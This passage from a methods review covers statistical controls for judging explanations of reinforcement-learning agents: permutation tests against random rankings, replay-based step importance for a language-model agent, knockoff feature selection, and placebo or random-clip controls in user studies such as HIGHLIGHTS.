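Using the same rule for the random rankings keeps the permutation test valid, but the reported percentages remain too high. Researchers can show the raw curve next to the running maximum, or choose a budget using the first set of episodes and then measure the policy pruned at that budget again in new episodes.

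The same principle applies whenever someone uses data to choose something. Suppose four options each succeed 10% of the time, and each gets 16 trials. The option that does best in those trials will have an average success rate of 18% in them, but only 10% in new ones. Pouget and colleagues run their pruned policies after computing the ranking, so they don't evaluate SBFL on the runs that produced the ranking. But they use the same test episodes to determine which formula and budget look best and to calculate the reward they report.

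### Replaying the steps of a language-model agent

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used separate data and permutation tests to check importance scores for the steps of a language-model agent. The agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, does household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld. One set of scores, called implicit credit, measures the probability that the agent's own model assigns to an action when given the episode's outcome. For the other set, a larger language model rates each step −1, 0 or 1.

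To measure importance directly, the program restores an episode to the point just before a step. It then takes the original action again and lets the agent continue to the end, repeating this several times. It does the same for four alternatives drawn from the agent's own policy. The measured importance is

$$A = p(\text{original action}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(\text{alternative } k),$$

where *p* is the probability of completing the task. Repeating the original action matters because an episode that failed once might have succeeded on another try.

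In the first round, each action got three continuations. Zhang defined each step's noise floor as the standard deviation of the outcome when the agent repeats the original action. The noise floor was zero in 86% of the 1,768 steps measured, but three repeats often agree by chance. In 1,184 steps every continuation failed, but this only rules out differences in success probability above 0.63.

The measured importance was nonzero in 540 steps. When Zhang randomly reassigned each step's outcomes among its actions, the number of nonzero values expected by chance was 537. A nonzero value is therefore no evidence that the choice of action mattered in a particular step, and doesn't justify calling that step critical.

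A second round tested how consistent the replays are with each other. It covered four steps from each of 43 episodes. Each action had 16 continuations in each of two independent banks, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The table compares the full second bank with increasing amounts of data from the first.

| Continuations per action in the first bank | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the values (Pearson) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
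| Correlation of the ranks (Spearman) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

More replays made the values agree much better, but improved agreement on their order only slightly. This is probably because a few steps with large effects dominate the agreement between values, while most steps have effects so close to zero that noise determines their order. In the full second bank, Zhang could distinguish the effect from zero for only three of the 172 steps.

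Agreement within episodes was better. Of the 150 pairs of steps that neither bank scored as equal, the two banks ranked the same step higher in 103 (69%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even so, an accurate explanation could score badly against a reference this noisy. Anyone using replays as a reference should first measure how well two sets of replays agree.

The permutation test used the first round's data. For each episode, Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured importance, then took the median across episodes. Zhang then shuffled the scores within each episode 10,000 times, recalculating the median each time. The judge's median was 0.114, and only 11 shuffles produced a median at least that high, giving a p-value of 0.0024 after a correction for testing two sets of scores. Implicit credit had a median of 0.019 and a p-value of 0.31. The judge's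 scores therefore beat chance, but their correlation with measured importance is small.

An earlier analysis of the same data compared each episode's scores with only one shuffle. In that analysis, the judge's advantage was 0.026 (p = 0.39). In simulations with a known relationship between scores and importance, the test with many shuffles detected the relationship in about 90% of datasets, while the older test detected it in fewer than 62%. Both tests had a false-positive rate of at most 3% for each score. The tests also differ in other ways, so the number of shuffles may not explain the whole improvement.

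Shuffling within an episode also assumes that any score could belong to any step. If late steps tend to matter more and the judge tends to rate late steps higher, the judge could pass the test without identifying which late steps matter. Shuffling only among steps from the same part of the episode would test for this, as matching on visit frequency does for states.

Zhang then tested whether the scores help repair 30 failed episodes. The program picked the lowest-scoring of four steps, used the first bank to choose the alternative action with the most successes, and used the second bank to measure how well that choice worked. With implicit credit, the agent succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% when it repeated the original action at the same step.

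That gain of 8.5 points doesn't show that implicit credit found the right step. When the program picked one of the four steps at random and chose the alternative in the same way, the agent succeeded 6.9% of the time. Implicit credit led by 3.3 points, with an adjusted confidence interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Averaging over all four steps instead of using one random pick raised the chance level to 7.9% and cut the lead to 2.3 points, so almost a third of the original lead came from an unlucky random pick.

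Thirty episodes were also too few. Zhang estimates that the experiment had about a 45% chance of detecting a true five-point advantage for implicit credit, and that 80 episodes would raise this to about 91%. A result like this leaves open whether the scores are useful.

Another finding weakened when Zhang collected new replays. In the original banks, choosing the alternative with the most successes beat choosing the first one listed by 7.5 points. With two new banks and a wider choice of steps, the advantage was 0.8 points. The wider choice may account for some of the drop, but a researcher relying on the first result alone would have been far too confident.

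### Synthetic copies of input features

For input features, the scores of random noise columns can serve as a cut-off, but this cut-off can be too low. Suppose that a car's speed affects its reward, while engine loudness rises with speed but has no effect on the reward. A method may score loudness above the random columns because loudness carries information about speed and they don't. Loudness would then pass the test, although it adds nothing once the speed is known.

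Knockoffs are synthetic copies designed to prevent this. The copy of engine noise has the same correlation with speed as the real measurement, but no further connection to the reward. More precisely, swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the technique to agents' recorded experience.

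The program fits a model that predicts the reward from the real features and their copies, then compares the importance of each feature with that of its copy:

$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j,$$

where *Z*<sub>j</sub> is the importance of feature *j* and *Z̃*<sub>j</sub> that of its copy. If a feature is useless, its copy is as likely to win as to lose, so *W*<sub>j</sub> is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. The program selects every feature with *W*<sub>j</sub> ≥ *t*, using the smallest threshold *t* for which

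$$\frac{\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

The limit *q* controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are useless. If ten features have *W* ≥ 0.5 and two have *W* ≤ −0.5, about 20% of the ten are probably useless. A stricter version adds one to the numerator of the fraction (here 2/10). With a limit of 10%, it selects either no features or at least ten, so it is unsuitable for finding two or three important inputs.

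Selecting only the features that predict the immediate reward misses those that matter later, while selecting features that predict the whole next state keeps every feature that helps predict its own future, even if it is irrelevant. Ma and colleagues therefore start with the features that predict the reward, add those that predict the next values of the features already selected, and repeat until the set stops growing.

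The problem used to test all three approaches had 20 features. Feature 1 affected the reward, feature 2 affected the next value of feature 1, and features 3 to 11 only predicted themselves. The rest were noise. The repeated procedure usually selected features 1 and 2. Predicting only the reward selected feature 1, and predicting the whole next state selected features 1 to 11.

The usual guarantee requires independent observations, but neighbouring steps in an episode resemble each other. Ma and colleagues therefore split the data so that steps from the same episode are well separated within each part. They run the selection on every part and keep the features that at least half of the parts select. The guarantee still depends on the influence of past steps fading quickly and on the copies being accurate. In CartPole and LunarLander, that influence doesn't fade quickly, but in tests with hundreds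 of useless features added, the procedure selected all the real features and almost none of the useless ones.

It reduced 47 measurements from sepsis patients' hospital records to three, two of them about urine output. A treatment policy trained on those three had an estimated reward of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for one trained on all 47. The estimates come from past records, since nobody treated patients with either policy.

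This selection identifies the features a good policy needs, which may differ from those an existing policy uses. To study an existing policy, researchers could predict its action instead of the reward, then compare an attribution's ranking with the list of features found to be connected with the action. The knockoff copies would not test the attribution directly, because a finished network has no inputs for them. *Where to Intervene* (2025) uses knockoffs to select actions while an agent is still learning, not to explain a finished policy.

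### A checklist for importance rankings

Some of these criteria have direct experimental support, while others rest mainly on the arithmetic and examples above.

- Compare the ranking with at least 99 random ones that use the same states, default action, number of episodes and number of attempts. Phipson and Smyth justify the p-value, and Zhang's simulations support using many shuffles. The case for shuffling SBFL's four formulas together is theoretical.
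- Control for visit frequency, ideally by shuffling only among states that the agent visits about equally often. The nearest experimental support comes from Salla and Stepputtis, who matched on the amount of processing instead.
- Report the size of the lead with an interval, and say whether the interval covers episodes, random orders, computed rankings or trained policies. Zhang's results show why a p-value isn't enough, since the judge's scores clearly beat chance with a correlation of only 0.114. Zhang also fixed five percentage points as the smallest gain of practical interest.
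- Use separate episodes to compute the ranking, to choose a formula or budget, and to measure the final result. Zhang's separate banks show how to do this. The size of the bias in published restoration curves is unknown, because correcting it would require new runs.
- Repeat the test with another default action and with newly trained policies. Pouget and colleagues provide evidence for changing the default, which shrank SBFL's lead in CartPole. The case for ranking under one default and testing under another, and for retraining the policy, rests on argument alone so far.

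## Random explanations as controls in studies with people

A ranking can satisfy that checklist even if a viewer learns nothing from it. In Pong, the steps just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle decide the point, so a ranking that puts them first should do well in tests that replace the agent's decisions. But anyone who knows the game could name those steps without seeing the agent play. A strong agent and a weak one might even have the same top-ranked steps, in which case the rankings wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

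To find out whether a ranking helps people, researchers have to show it to them and measure what they can do afterwards. One way is to show a summary, a short video of the highest-ranked moments. Viewers will learn something from any video of the agent playing, and they may feel better informed just because they were given an explanation. A control group that watches the same number of equally long clips, chosen at random, experiences both effects, so any difference between the groups comes from how the clips were chosen.

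### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers call an explanation that adds no information "placebic". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested such explanations in a program that taught people two chess tactics. When someone made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, the program recommended the right one. One group also read a real explanation, such as that the move uses a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. Another group read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew, and a third read no explanation. The researchers argue that a group without explanations is too weak a control, because people will be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none.

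The same team ran a larger test in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should claim a US Social Security pension to get the largest total payout. Participants practised on ten cases with real explanations, placebo explanations or none, then solved ten more without help. The group with real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025). The two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown this difference.

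The advantage in average error was less certain against the group with no explanations (p = 0.073). The three groups were the same size, so the smaller p-value against the placebo group means that the placebo group had the largest average error. Its difference from the group with no explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.47), but it shows that a placebo control isn't stricter on every measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including a group without explanations and, when comparing methods, another with alternatives such as random explanations.

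The effect of empty ("placebo") explanations on trust also seems to vary. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study of a food-recommendation app in which placebo explanations raised trust as much as real ones. In another study they describe, placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) recommends placebo controls where practical, and considers objective measures less susceptible to the placebo effect than people's opinions.

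A random video summary is a harder control to beat than a placebo sentence, because it shows real behaviour that viewers can learn from.

### Important moments against random ones

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compared important and random moments using three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. The HIGHLIGHTS program ranks states by the best-minus-worst gap, then makes a summary of five clips, each 40 states long, around the highest-ranked states.

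Both controls also had five clips of 40 states. The clips in "Random" came from random points in the agent's play, and those in "First" were the earliest ones, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out. Participants saw two agents summarized by the same method and chose which one should play on their behalf. They couldn't see the game score. They earned ten cents for each correct choice, and someone who guessed would be right half the time.

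In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with Random. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.008, which is still good evidence. In a second experiment, with 48 new participants, the odds ratio was larger, at 3.1. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version that avoids clips that resemble one another, had an odds ratio of 5.2 compared with Random.

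The odds ratio for HIGHLIGHTS compared with First was 12. First was especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the better agent took more risks early in the game, which viewers mistook for bad play. Without the random control, most of HIGHLIGHTS' advantage over First would have looked like a benefit of choosing important states.

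People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random but were no more confident. When they compared two summaries of the same agent on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference, the median rating was 5, only slightly favouring HIGHLIGHTS over Random. The preference was statistically significant only for the best agent.

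These results show that the selection helped people recognise the better agent, but importance may not be the only reason. Random clips come from random time steps, so they mostly show common situations, while a random ranking of states makes rare states as likely to be chosen as common ones. HIGHLIGHTS could therefore have gained some of its lead by showing unusual situations. Participants also often justified their choices by saying that an agent was eating ghosts, which earns at least 200 points each time. Clips of the moments when the score rose most would need no value estimates and might have worked just as well. For HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a fairer control would also remove similar clips from the random summary.

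### Adding saliency maps to the summaries

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested the choice of clips and the addition of saliency maps. They divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random summaries, with or without saliency maps as a green overlay. Each summary had five clips totaling less than 20 seconds of play. Because a single random summary could be unusually good or bad, they made ten and assigned them to participants at random.

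The agents played the Atari version of the game and differed in their rewards. One received the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player. They rated their satisfaction after each task.

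The effect size in the table is the rank-biserial correlation. If there are no ties, a value of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen person from the important-clips group beats one from the random-clips group 67% of the time.

| Measure | Saliency maps | Important clips | Random clips | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of agent | No | 70% | 54% | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Correct choice of agent | Yes | 71% | 65% | 0.13 | 0.180 |
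| Score for selecting objects | No | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Score for selecting objects | Yes | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.00003 |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (out of 5) | No | 3.63 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.021 |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (out of 5) | Yes | 3.52 | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.035 |

With random clips and no maps, people were barely better than guessing at choosing the better agent (the confidence interval, 45% to 64%, includes 50%). Important clips helped in this task, but people weren't significantly more satisfied with them. In the strategy task, with the same participants and the same kind of video, important clips improved both understanding and satisfaction. Better understanding therefore didn't always come with clearly higher satisfaction.

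The largest effect, 0.58, is easy to misread because adding saliency maps halved the object score for random clips and hardly changed it for important ones. The researchers tested only whether the maps improved scores, and their p-value of 0.965 for random clips suggests that the maps lowered them. A one-sided test for harm would give a p-value of about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07. The maps may have confused people when the clips showed little of interest.

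The object scores are also low compared with a simple strategy. Selecting Pac-Man earned a point for each of the three agents, because the researchers counted the player's position as a source of information for all of them. The reported scores appear to be totals across the agents, so someone who selected only Pac-Man each time would have scored 3 without watching any videos, which is higher than every group's average. The difference between important and random clips is still meaningful because the same scoring rule applied to everyone, but even the best groups may not have understood the agents well.

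Another limit is that participants in the important-clips groups all saw the same summary of each agent. With 33 people in a group, each of the ten random summaries had only three or four viewers. The p-values in the table therefore show how reliably people responded to these particular videos, not how well the method would do with new recordings. A permutation test ranking the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary against the ten random ones could not give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

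The importance formula also differed from the original. Huber and colleagues used the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions, because the agents had rarely tried some of the nine actions, so the lowest value estimates were unreliable. But two actions can have nearly the same effect, such as moving left and moving up-left beside a wall. If both are safe and all others are fatal, the gap is close to zero, and the summary may leave out an important moment.

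Saliency maps had no significant benefit on any measure. The most promising results were for choosing between agents from random clips (65% correct with maps and 54% without, p = 0.062) and for written descriptions of strategy after important clips (p = 0.088). The descriptions improved mainly because more people noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. People might have learned the same thing from a green circle drawn around Pac-Man in every frame, so that would make a good control. The study had random clips but no random or fixed maps, so it can't separate the effect of the maps' content from the effect of highlighting in general.

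A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), describes saliency maps as lacking as a supplement to policy summaries. It combines the summaries with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward instead.

### Asking which explanation people prefer

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 41 people about StateMask, which finds the time steps where random actions would do the most harm. Participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend, with critical steps marked by StateMask, EDGE and the two value-based methods. They then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. When the agent was near-optimal, 71% of participants chose StateMask, compared with 59% when it was weaker.

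If people had no preference among the four methods, about ten of the 41 would have chosen StateMask. About 29 and 24 actually did, far too many to be chance, so the survey is good evidence that these participants found StateMask's choices more natural in these videos. The participants were a convenience sample, and 29% were experts in explaining reinforcement learning or had published on it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask is better at helping people understand a policy, but they didn't measure understanding, for example by asking participants to predict the agent's next move or identify the better of two agents. Matching intuition can even be a drawback, because an explanation is most useful when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Participants strongly preferred StateMask, but it had no clear advantage in the attacks on the same game, where it was level with LazyMDP at 10% of the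 steps.

Including a random option would have shown whether people could distinguish the methods being compared from chance. But people would probably find random steps less intuitive anyway, so a more demanding control would mark the moments around each kick without using the agent. People might like that explanation just as much, although it would contain no information about the policy.

### Replacing viewers with a score

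Studies with people are slow, so some researchers try to measure the quality of demonstrations by computer. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) presents REACT, which searches for starting positions that lead to varied behaviour. REACT begins with a random set of positions, which also serves as the control. It then changes and recombines them over 40 generations, keeping those that score best for diversity and for differences in how certain the agent is.

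In gridworlds, REACT's demonstrations had significantly higher fidelity than the random ones. This fidelity score is adapted from EDGE's, but it doesn't involve random actions. It is

$$S = \sum_{\tau} \frac{|\tau|}{L}\,\bigl|\bar{R} - r_\tau\bigr|,$$

where |τ| is the length of a demonstration, *L* the total length of all of them, *r*<sub>τ</sub> the reward of each one, and *R̄* the average size of the rewards, ignoring minus signs. Altmann and colleagues interpret a high score as good coverage of the policy's behaviour.

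The comparison gives REACT many more attempts than the control, much as taking the best of four formulas gave SBFL extra attempts. A fairer control would draw as many random starting positions as REACT tries and keep the best set.

The score can also be higher for repetitive demonstrations. In one of their grids, reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs one, and a run that never reaches the goal ends after 100 steps with −100. Two identical failures have an average absolute reward of 100, so each reward of −100 differs from that average by 200, and the score is 200. Replacing one failure with a ten-step success lowers the score to about 157. The formula therefore ranks the two identical failures higher, although a viewer would learn more from seeing one success and one failure.
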